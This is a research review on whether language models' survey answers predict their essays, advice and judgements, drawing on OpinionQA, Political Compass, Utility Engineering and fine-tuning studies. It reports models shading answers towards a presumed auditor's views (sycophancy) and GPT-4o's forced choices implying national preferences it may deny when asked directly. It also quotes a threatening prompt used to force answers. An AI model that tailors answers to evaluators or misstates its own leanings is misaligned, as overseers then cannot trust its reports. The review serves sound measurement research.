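# Do language models' survey answers predict how they write, converse and advise?

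## What survey agreement measures and what transfer would mean

Language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and people use them to write, talk things through and get advice. Since about 2023, researchers have used questionnaires from social science and psychology to study the opinions and values in that text. They ask a model the questions that pollsters ask people, record which options it picks, and use those answers to describe it as, for example, left-leaning or closer in outlook to Americans than to Turks. These descriptions matter mostly for what they imply about how the model behaves when it isn't choosing from a list of options, and whether they hold there has to be tested separately.

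One item in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs, states that when jobs are scarce, employers "should give priority to people of this country over immigrants". Respondents answer on a scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. A researcher can paste the item into a language model's prompt and get back the letter of one of the answers. A student might ask the same model for an essay on whether employers should favour citizens in a recession. The owner of a small firm might tell it that she has one vacancy and two equally good applicants, one of them a recent immigrant, and ask whom to hire.

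All three requests involve the same value, but they differ in how freely the model can respond. On the survey, it has to choose an option, even if only the midpoint or "don't know". In the essay, it can hedge, for example by presenting both sides without reaching a conclusion. With the employer, it may reframe the question, changing which consideration is at issue, by discussing employment law or suggesting a trial week for each applicant. That might be good advice, but a reader could hardly infer from it which survey option the model would choose.

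### The 2023 datasets and the main questionnaires

OpinionQA is one of two datasets that set the pattern for most later work. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US respondents. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it. All 60 groups answered more like the public as a whole than any model did. Most models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other.

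A few months later, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method across countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers tested one model, trained by their employer, Anthropic, and its answers were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. The answers moved towards Russian opinion when the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, but stayed closer to American opinion than to Russian when the researchers only translated the questions into Russian.

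Both teams had a practical reason to use multiple choice, since fixed options are far easier to score than free text, and both acknowledged the drawback. Santurkar and colleagues justified their study by pointing to dialogue agents and writing assistants, but in their limitations they call it "an open question" whether a match found through multiple choice would show up in such uses.

Researchers have since borrowed many other instruments, and four recur. In the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, interviewers record people's answers as numbers, most often on a scale from 1 to 10. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires measure ten basic values, including security, benevolence and achievement. Several versions use short portraits of a person, and the respondent rates on a six-point scale how similar she is to that person. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, from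 the University of Texas at Austin, has an example in this style: "She likes to take risks. She is always looking for adventures." In Schwartz's Human Values Scale, the score for each value is the mean of the ratings on its items, according to documentation from the social-science institute GESIS. The Political Compass Test places a respondent on two axes, economic left to right and authoritarian to libertarian. The Big Five model describes personality with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), gives "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable" as a typical item.

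Answers to these instruments make different kinds of claims. The item about jobs and immigrants concerns how employers ought to act. The Big Five item is a self-report, a statement about the respondent's own values, traits or tendencies, so behaviour can contradict it much more directly. If a model rates itself as outgoing and then writes curt replies, its self-description is inaccurate. But a model that disagrees with giving citizens priority can still write a balanced essay without contradicting its answer.

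### How researchers read an answer from a model

The most common way to survey a language model is to measure the probability it gives each answer option, without having it write a full reply. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, describe this method as the de facto standard and trace it to OpinionQA. The researcher writes the question, lists the options under the letters A, B, C and so on, and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The model then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researcher keeps only the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, if the letters A to D receive 4, 8, 20 and 8 per cent, or 40 per cent in total, the rescaled survey answer is 10, 20, 50 and 20 per cent. The result leaves out the other 60 per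 cent, some of which may belong to openings such as "I" or "My".

Some providers of commercial models reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so researchers often record the option the model writes. They may instruct it to reply with only one option, or restrict its vocabulary so that it can produce only a valid option. If the instruction also rules out neutral and mixed answers, the format is called a forced choice. Each reply gives only one answer, so researchers have to repeat the question many times to estimate a distribution.

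A third approach lets the model reply in its own words. A person or a second language model (an LLM judge) then sorts the reply into one of the survey's options. The result still counts as a survey answer, because both the question and the options come from the survey, but the reply itself looks much more like text from ordinary use.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight variants of these approaches over 32 million simulated answers and found significant differences between them. The answer attributed to a model therefore depends partly on how a researcher reads it. They aimed to imitate individual human respondents, so their results do not show which variant best captures a model's own leanings.

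Scoring only the letter of the chosen answer also loses information. Durmus and colleagues print a model's reply to the question whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model picks "Depends on the situation" and then adds that, as an AI system, it makes no moral judgments. Scoring the letter would record a moral position that the model declines to take in its text.

### Endorsement and population match

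"Survey agreement" can mean two things. Endorsement is a model's agreement with a statement, expressed by choosing an option or a rating. Population match is how closely the distribution of the model's answers matches that of some human population. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, makes much the same distinction between studies that score answers with an evaluation key, as with the Political Compass Test, and studies that compare answers with population data.

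OpinionQA measures population match. Most of its options have an order, from "a great deal" down to "not at all", and Santurkar and colleagues wanted a measure that respects it. If every person answered "a great deal", a model that always chose "a fair amount" should count as nearer than one that always chose "not at all". Many standard measures of the difference between two distributions would treat the two models alike. The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other when a step between neighbouring options costs 1. With W for this distance and N for the number of options, leaving out refusals, the score for one question is

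score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. A score of 1 means identical distributions, and 0 means that everyone sits at one end of the scale and the model at the other.

Suppose people split 10, 20, 40 and 30 per cent over four ordered options and a model always picks the third. Turning the human distribution into the model's means moving the 10 per cent on the first option two steps (0.2), the 20 per cent on the second one step (0.2) and the 30 per cent on the fourth one step back (0.3). These add up to a distance of 0.7, which gives a score of 1 − 0.7/3, or about 0.77. The table compares this model with three other invented ones.

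| Model's answers over the four options | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 20 / 40 / 30, as among people | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Always the third | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| Always the first | 1.9 | 0.37 |

The model gets a fairly high score, 0.77, even though it shows none of the disagreement that exists among people. A model that answers at random scores even higher. Both cases are plausible. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that some apparent matches between a model and a group arise because the model spreads its answers almost evenly, and so resembles whichever group is most evenly split.

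GlobalOpinionQA uses a different measure, 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the two sets of percentages option by option and ignores any order among the options. Here too, the model can strongly favour a single answer when the public is divided. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model assigned a probability of 1.35 per cent to the economy, while 41.2 per cent of Americans and 83.08 per cent of Russians chose it.

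Averages over questions also hide how opinions go together. For instance, people who want a larger role for religion may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlate, across people in the human data and across repeated runs in the models, and then how far apart the two patterns are. In one set-up, a Mistral model's average answers were about as close to American ones as one Western country's are to another's. Its pattern of correlations, however, did not resemble that of any of these populations. It was 1.62 from the American pattern on his measure, while the countries he compared were between 0.64 and 0.95 from each other.

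The main problem with using population match to study transfer is that the score may not show which position a model takes. If people split evenly over a yes-or-no question, a model that always answers yes and one that always answers no both score 0.5, but their essays would take opposite sides if they followed the survey answers. Predicting what a model will write therefore requires knowing its endorsements. A fair test of population match in essays would collect many essays from the model on each issue and compare the spread of their positions with the spread of human views.

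### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer is the degree to which survey answers predict or shape behaviour outside the survey. Researchers have looked for at least four kinds of transfer.

- The same position on the same issue: a model disagrees that citizens should come first for jobs, and its essay on the subject argues against such a rule.
- The same ranking of models: of 25 models, the one that rates itself most talkative also writes the longest replies.
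- Change that goes together: an instruction to act extraverted raises a model's extraversion score and makes its social-media posts livelier too.
- An effect of training: developers train a model on one country's survey answers, and the advice it gives afterwards shifts towards that country's norms.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. If all 25 models disagreed with priority for citizens and argued against it in their essays, their positions would carry over perfectly, but the survey could not rank the models because they would not differ. If every model hedged in its essays, but those that disagreed most strongly in the survey hedged a little less, the ranking would carry over, but most readers would be unable to find a position in any single essay.

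A model's ratings of statements about itself allow a graded version of the test for position. If it agrees more with one statement than with another, its behaviour should lean the same way. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) checked this against situational judgment tests, which describe a concrete scene and examine how the model responds. Within individual models the relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative, with higher self-ratings going with lower behaviour scores. The researchers analysed comparisons between models separately, and readers of such studies should also keep the two analyses separate.

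One result on changes within a model is more favourable. Serapio-García and colleagues, whose work Ye and colleagues summarise, used prompts to give a model different personalities and found that its resulting questionnaire scores could predict how it performed a later task. This shows that a prompt can change survey answers and behaviour together, but not whether a model's answers predict anything without such a prompt.

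Training is the only one of the four in which the survey answers themselves are the cause. It can have effects that someone who wanted a culturally faithful assistant would not intend. Libovický cites work by Adilazuarda and colleagues, who found that training on World Values Survey data can make a model portray different cultures as more alike and can damage its factual knowledge.

### Correlation and reliability

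Studies that rank models usually report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For example, r is 1 if the wordiness of models' writing rises in an exact straight line with the wordiness they report, 0 if the two have no linear relation, and negative if models that report more wordiness tend to write less wordily. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that the line accounts for, so an r of 0.4 corresponds to 16 per cent and an r of 0.09 to less than 1 per cent.

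Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviours particular to language models, such as refusing too readily or adding unwanted disclaimers. He then had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' free text. Across the five tendencies that the questionnaire measured, the average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that includes zero. Wordiness was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

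The correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour could still be 1 if every model's questionnaire score overstated its impulsiveness by 20 points. Some studies therefore also report the size of the gap. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), the average gap between questionnaire scores and behaviour in concrete scenarios was 22.7 percentage points. It reached 47.5 for rash action under negative emotion, where questionnaire answers often indicated more impulsiveness than the models' behaviour did.

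Interpreting a gap or a low correlation requires knowing how repeatable the scores are, which reliability expresses as a number from 0 to 1. One way to estimate reliability is to split the test questions or scenarios into two halves, score each half separately and correlate the results. When reliability is low, noise alone can pull a correlation towards zero. *Your LLM, Your Style* reports a reliability of 0.933 for its behaviour profiles, so chance variation in those profiles is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Scores can still be reliable but inaccurate, like those from a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy.

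## The view that survey answers carry over to behaviour

Researchers who expect survey answers to carry over to behaviour usually start from how language models learn. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) argue that training text holds traces of the personalities, values and prejudices of the people who wrote it, and that a model inevitably picks some of these up. They call what the model picks up "traits", but stress that the word is a metaphor. They argue that the same traits may appear when a model answers a questionnaire and when it screens job applicants, monitors social-media posts or runs a chatbot. On this view, survey answers and other behaviour should match because both reflect dispositions that came from training, even if the answers don't cause the behaviour.

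If survey answers carry over to behaviour, surveys could save developers a lot of work. A developer can give a 300-item questionnaire to every new version of a model, but can't test each one on every kind of request before release. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) proposes using personality tests this way, to predict toxic behaviour across many tasks and make other safety testing more efficient.

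Pellert and colleagues mostly assume a link between survey answers and behaviour. They gave questionnaires to several older models and called for further studies of how the resulting profiles relate to what models do in applications. Other researchers have looked for that link, but they differ widely in what they count as behaviour. Their evidence concerns what models endorse, including self-reports and stated preferences, not how closely the models' answers match a population's.

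### Personas and partisan training text

Serapio-García and colleagues first checked whether personality questionnaires give usable scores for language models. They gave 18 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and a separate 44-item one. For GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model trained to follow instructions, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. For Llama 2 models not trained to follow instructions, the correlation was about zero.

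To test behaviour, they wrote 2,250 persona prompts. Each combined one of 50 short biographies with adjectives that set one trait to one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Under each prompt, a model answered the 300-item questionnaire and, separately, wrote social-media status updates. They then scored the updates with Apply Magic Sauce, a program that estimates personality from text, and used those scores as their measure of behaviour.

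Across four models, questionnaire scores and post scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

However, the correlation was measured across personas, so it does not test a model's default answers. A model prompted to play an extremely anxious character gives higher ratings on items about worry and also uses words such as "stressed" and "nervous" in its posts, but any model that follows instructions well will do both. The comparison with people is also unbalanced, because the prompts spread each trait evenly from one extreme to the other, whereas most people score somewhere in the middle. A wider spread tends to raise a correlation.

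The result supports a narrower use of questionnaires. A company with twenty draft personas for its chatbot could probably use one to find the personas most likely to write irritable posts. It would still have to check the chatbot's conversations, because the researchers tested only single requests. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a news article from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and still act aggressively in a real task under the same prompts.

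Changing a model's training text is a more direct test of the mechanism that Pellert and colleagues describe. In an early study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) placed 14 language models and their variants on the Political Compass. One was RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation. They trained four new versions of it on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. Most versions moved only a little on the compass. The largest move came from left-leaning Reddit text, which took the social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

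Feng and colleagues next trained the original RoBERTa and the four new versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for all five. The researchers measured behaviour by how accurately the models applied the labels. On one hate speech dataset, average accuracy over the two classes was between 88.3 and 88.8 per cent for all five. For misinformation it ranged from 86.0 to 88.8 per cent, and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored lowest.

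The differences by target were small but more suggestive. On hate speech against Black people, the two left-trained versions scored 89.9 and 89.8 and the two right-trained versions 88.8 and 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-trained versions did slightly better. The pattern did not hold for hate speech against men, where one right-trained version had the best score of the four (86.9) and the other the worst (83.7). On misinformation, the left-trained versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and the right-trained versions did the reverse.

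These results support the premise that training text can affect both a model's survey answers and its later work. They don't show that someone who knew only the compass scores could have predicted the errors. Showing this would take many more than five versions, and Feng and colleagues didn't test the other models as detectors.

### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offer evidence from models in their default state. They gave 23 models forced choices between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to say which outcome they would prefer by replying only "A" or "B". They were asked about each pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing "A" wouldn't look like a preference.

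If models answered each question at random, their preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether a single scale of value could account for all of a model's choices. They gave each outcome a utility that varies around a mean μ with variance σ², which makes the probability of choosing x over y

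P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted choices that the researchers had held back. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense" and may guide what models do.

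A model's forced choices may be consistent with each other but differ from its replies to users, and Mazeika and colleagues describe a possible example. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that it may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly. They take this as a reason to trust large sets of forced choices over direct questions. But if a user asked directly and got that denial, the forced choices would have mispredicted the reply.

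Their one test in free text asked questions such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire, and counted the option it named as its behaviour. The largest models named the option with the highest utility in just over 60 per cent of cases. This is fairly good evidence that survey answers carry over to behaviour without personas or extra training, since a model naming paintings at random would rarely name the one with the highest utility. But the question is very close to the original forced choice with the list of options removed. It gives the model little reason to hedge or reframe, and the answer has no consequences.

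### Training a model on survey ratings

Another way to test the link is to change a model's survey answers and see whether its behaviour changes too. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) did this with Schwartz's ten values in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), Falcon3 7B, LLaMA3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

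They started with 594 descriptions of the values. One for achievement reads, "I am always eager to set high standards and work diligently to meet them." They combined the descriptions with differently worded instructions to make 16,000 questions, each asking for a rating from 1 to 6. Each model first rated every description, and its most common rating for a description across the wordings became the baseline. To lower one value, such as security, the researchers replaced all the ratings for that value with 1 and kept the other nine values at their baselines. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on this small dataset to reproduce the ratings, separately for each value.

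Training a model to reply with thousands of bare numbers might change its judgements whatever the numbers are. Nie and colleagues therefore trained a control version of each model on the same questions in the same way, but with every rating at its baseline. Differences between an altered version and its control should come from the changed ratings for one value.

The training had its intended effect on the survey answers. On descriptions that the models hadn't seen, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.26 points in Falcon3, 2.39 in LLaMA3.1 and 2.57 in Qwen3. Ratings of the other values changed by 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18 points.

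To measure behaviour, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, someone who has recently got out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. A person who values security highly should side with the writer, and one who values it less should side with the friend. GPT-4o labelled each post with the most relevant value and the verdicts expected from people who care a lot or a little about it. Two human annotators rated the reasonableness of 290 of these labels on a five-point scale, giving the values an average of 4.10 and the expected verdicts 4.38.

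The models didn't write a reply to the post. The researchers computed the probability of three labels (in the wrong, not in the wrong, neutral) and compared each altered version with its control:

shift = change in the "cares little" verdict − change in the "cares a lot" verdict + 0.5 × change in the remaining verdict

Suppose the control gives a 60 per cent probability that the writer is in the right, 10 per cent to neutral and 30 per cent that the writer is in the wrong. The version with lowered security gives 50, 10 and 40. The shift is the sum of the sizes of these changes, 10 + 0 + 10, or 20 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the probability has moved from one verdict to another. A fairly large shift can therefore leave the most likely verdict unchanged.

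The weighted average shift was 5.1 per cent for Falcon3, 10.6 per cent for LLaMA3.1 and 18.5 per cent for Qwen3. The table shows the fall in survey ratings and the shift in Reddit judgements for each of the seven values with enough posts.

| Value lowered | Posts | Falcon3 (rating drop / shift, %) | LLaMA3.1 (rating drop / shift, %) | Qwen3 (rating drop / shift, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 1.84 / 12.5 | 2.37 / 25.6 | 2.96 / 8.7 |
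| Achievement | 95 | 3.02 / 13.7 | 3.30 / 19.2 | 2.60 / 39.6 |
| Power | 243 | 1.50 / −0.9 | 1.57 / 7.4 | 1.86 / 5.4 |
| Security | 500 | 2.76 / 10.6 | 3.07 / 12.4 | 2.99 / 60.7 |
| Conformity | 500 | 2.32 / −3.6 | 1.88 / −2.4 | 3.13 / −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 2.58 / 3.5 | 3.57 / 9.0 | 3.53 / 14.0 |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.22 / 3.6 | 2.66 / 8.2 | 3.32 / 14.6 |

Five of the seven values shifted judgements in the expected direction in all three models, but power did so reliably only in LLaMA3.1. The effect varied a good deal between values. Security alone accounts for more than half of Qwen3's average, which would be about 9.5 per cent if security were left out.

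For conformity, survey ratings fell clearly in every model, but judgements moved slightly the wrong way. Nie and colleagues suspected the wording, because about three quarters of the conformity descriptions used terms of restraint such as "follow", "obey" and "rules". When they had GPT-4o rewrite these descriptions as things a person actively does, the shifts became positive, at 3.6, 2.8 and 2.0 per cent. Rewriting the descriptions of three successful values in terms of restraint weakened their effect in all three models. Training on the same value with the same rating of 1 can therefore affect behaviour differently depending on how the descriptions are phrased.

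Training in the other direction, with the target value's ratings set to 6, had much weaker effects. The average shifts towards the "cares a lot" verdict were 0.6, 3.6 and 2.1 per cent. The models already rated most values highly, which left little room to raise them.

The researchers also compared their method with two established ones. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to favour one text over another, here a statement opposing the value over one affirming it. It produced average shifts of 1.1, −3.6 and 0.3 per cent. Activation steering changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its parameters. Its average shifts were between −0.8 and 1.2 per cent. Survey training was clearly the most effective of the three on this benchmark. But all three methods used the same 594 descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show how well preference optimisation could work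 with more or better pairs of texts.

A second behavioural test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based adventure games in which the model picks numbered actions and the benchmark tracks points, power-seeking and ethical violations. Lowering achievement reduced the game score and the number of violations in all three models. This is unsurprising, since the instructions tell the player to complete achievements and collect points. Lowering power had no consistent effect. Qwen3's game score rose while the other two models' scores fell, and LLaMA3.1 scored higher on power-seeking than its control. Nie and colleagues point out that their descriptions of power are mostly about legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, whereas the games record power-seeking and harm.

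Both tests had the models choose from a short list of answers. Someone who told a chatbot the story about the loan would get several paragraphs, perhaps with sympathy for both friends and a suggestion to lend a smaller sum. A shift of a few points between three labels might change that reply's conclusion, only its tone, or nothing a reader would notice. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests on open-ended advice, dialogue and long texts.

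### Causing behaviour and predicting it

Because it has a matched control, the experiment is good evidence that training on survey ratings can change a model's judgement. But a developer who wants to predict the behaviour of a model without this training needs evidence that the ratings it already gives predict what it will do. Those ratings might be a poor guide even if training on ratings changes judgement, because models also differ in other ways that affect their behaviour.

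Security ratings fell by about the same amount in all three models, between 2.76 and 3.07 points, but judgements shifted five to six times as much in Qwen3 as in Falcon3 or LLaMA3.1. Anyone predicting the shift in judgements from the survey answers alone would have been badly wrong about at least one model. Judgements may also shift when survey answers don't. Falcon3's survey rating for hedonism didn't change, but its judgements on the 20 relevant posts shifted by 8.1 per cent, though that was too few posts for the main comparison.

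Models that have not been fine-tuned to change their ratings also get them differently. Fine-tuning lowers a rating by changing the model's parameters, and those changes may also affect its judgements. A model's original high rating for security could have the same source as its judgements, as Pellert and colleagues would expect, or it could come from training that rewards agreeable answers to questions about values, however the model behaves elsewhere. High ratings for most values fit either explanation, and they leave little variation for telling models apart.

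By the same reasoning, the failure with conformity doesn't refute the view. Survey answers could predict behaviour without causing it if both reflect the same training. To test this, researchers would have to take many unmodified models, record how each rates security, and check whether those with lower ratings side with the friend more often. Nie and colleagues studied three models and asked a different question. Researchers have run this kind of test on personality questionnaires, and according to Contreras, models' self-reports don't predict their observed behaviour.

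## The view that survey answers depend on the survey format

The format of a questionnaire may determine much of a model's answer, which could explain the weak link Contreras found between models' self-reports and their writing. A survey prompt lists a few options, usually with an instruction to pick one, and its wording is easy to recognise as a test item. If these features shape the answer, a survey score describes how the model responds to questionnaires, and its essays and advice may differ considerably from its survey answers.

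### The Political Compass with and without force

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) shaped this view with *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, a study of the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models. Ten of these used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option, which some described as a way to bring out its true leanings.

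The researchers first gave ten models the propositions and the four options without telling them to choose. They counted an answer as valid if it picked a single option. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth, a version of GPT-3.5, gave one. Mistral 7B v0.1 gave the most, answering about three quarters of the propositions validly.

In a sample of 100 invalid answers, only 6 were refusals. Although 95 stressed that the model could not hold an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 for one side.

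The four instructions used to force an answer ranged from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two GPT-4 models gave almost no valid answers under any of them. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but not with those that added threats. Röttger and colleagues argue that a side a model picks only when forced is poor evidence of its default position.

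The remaining tests used the two models that answered most readily, and varied the opening question in ten ways, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral's economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 between two wordings, and GPT-3.5's from −1.5 to −3.2. For both models, the two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when asked for its view. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

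Finally, the researchers removed the options and asked for free text, such as a blog post giving the model's opinion of the proposition. GPT-4 labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels on at least 99 per cent of a sample of 200.

| Number of propositions, out of 62 | Mistral 7B v0.1 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answer without force | 47 | 1 |
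| Valid answer with force | 62 | 61 |
| Contradictory answers across ten wordings, multiple choice | 14 | 23 |
| Contradictory answers across ten wordings, free text | 10 | 13 |
| Mostly agrees in multiple choice, mostly disagrees in free text | 23 | 19 |
| Mostly disagrees in multiple choice, mostly agrees in free text | 0 | 0 |

Each model took opposite sides in the two formats on roughly a third of the propositions. All of these changes went from agreement in the survey to disagreement in the opinion piece, whereas random instability would have produced some in both directions. The models may tend to agree with survey statements, or to argue against a statement when they write an opinion piece, or both. *Framing the Narrative*, a 2026 study of political framing, treats a habit of agreeing as a known risk of multiple choice and added free-text answers partly for that reason.

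The free-text requests also differed from ordinary use, because they required the model to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing". The reversals therefore show that a model's position can change with the format when both formats require it to take one, but not how often it would take a position if it were free to hedge.

### What newer models have changed

Both of those models date from 2023, and it now seems easier to get an answer. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, obtained Political Compass scores from six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left on that test and on two sets of Pew questions.

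The answers still depended heavily on the prompt. On 500 Pew questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77 per cent of the time. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 per cent.

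Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that a plain survey prompt also suggests who is asking. When they asked the models who was probably asking the questions, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. On the most partisan items, 75 per cent of the replies gave the answer Democrats prefer as the one this person wanted. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured left lean comes from models adjusting their answers to suit this presumed questioner.

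The size of the shifts is good evidence that a single survey prompt does not measure a fixed position. The claim about the auditor is less certain because, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, a model's description of who is asking may not reflect what drives its answers. They also found that introducing the asker as a university researcher changed little, which could mean that the models already assumed a researcher or that they ignored the asker's profession.

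Newer models also differ in how often they take a side when they don't have to. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined what six assistants wrote on 107 political issues before the 2026 Swedish election. GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of them, whereas Grok most often wrote only in support of the proposition. A test without a neutral option would therefore misdescribe GPT's writing on many more issues than Grok's.

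### Labels, layout and decoding

Models also favour some options whatever those options contain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census survey about matters such as sex, income and health insurance. They shuffled the answers many times while keeping the labels in alphabetical order. A model that responds only to content should then choose the label A equally often as any other. For a question with k options, they defined

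A-bias = P(the model chooses "A") − 1/k

With two options, for example, a model that chooses A 80 per cent of the time has a bias of 0.3. All the models had a substantial bias, which was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Models trained to follow instructions were about as biased as the others. The bias remained when the researchers moved the label A away from the top of the list, so it is not just a preference for the first option.

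Models without instruction training gave nearly equal probabilities to all the options on every question once their answers were averaged over the different orders. People's answers are far less uniform. Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, but most say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Instruction-trained models varied more between questions. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but even they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

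A language model has no sex or income, so an even split is a reasonable response to some of these items. The pattern also helps to explain some results from opinion surveys. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models without further training were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. These groups' answers were the most evenly spread over the options within their categories.

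Changing the layout of a survey question can shift a model's answer as much as answers vary between countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the direction of the answer scale and, separately, varied whether models had to give an option's number or its full text. Neither change affects what the question means. Yet the changes often had a larger effect than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale.

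Khan and colleagues also had the models judge pairs of cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to give reasons before their ratings significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. Format is therefore a problem for behavioural tests as well as surveys, because a researcher who checks survey answers against hiring decisions has to choose a format for the decisions too.

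Survey answers also depend on how the researcher generates them. Libovický asked for either a bare number or a justification followed by a number. He also compared greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token, with random sampling. He measured distance from human opinion as the squared difference between average answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the questions.

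The close match between Mistral's average answers and American ones, mentioned earlier, appeared when the model was asked to justify its answers and the answers were sampled. The distance was then 0.022. Under greedy decoding it was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germans and Iranians, the most distant pair of populations in Libovický's study. He recommends asking for justifications and drawing at least 100 samples, which he considers closer to real use. This combination did not always bring models closer to people, however. With sampling, asking for justifications raised EuroLLM's distance from 0.059 to 0.125.

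### When neutral answers are ruled out

Forcing a model to choose can create a preference that it does not express in any other format. As the previous section described, Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a "no preference" option, it chose that option for every pair of countries.

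The forced choices may still show a small preference that a rating scale with a midpoint would miss. A person who calls two job applicants equally good, for example, may choose the same one every time if pressed. Mazeika and colleagues also used a different calculation. But the five-point scale is probably better for predicting what GPT-4o will tell a user who lets it treat the countries as equal.

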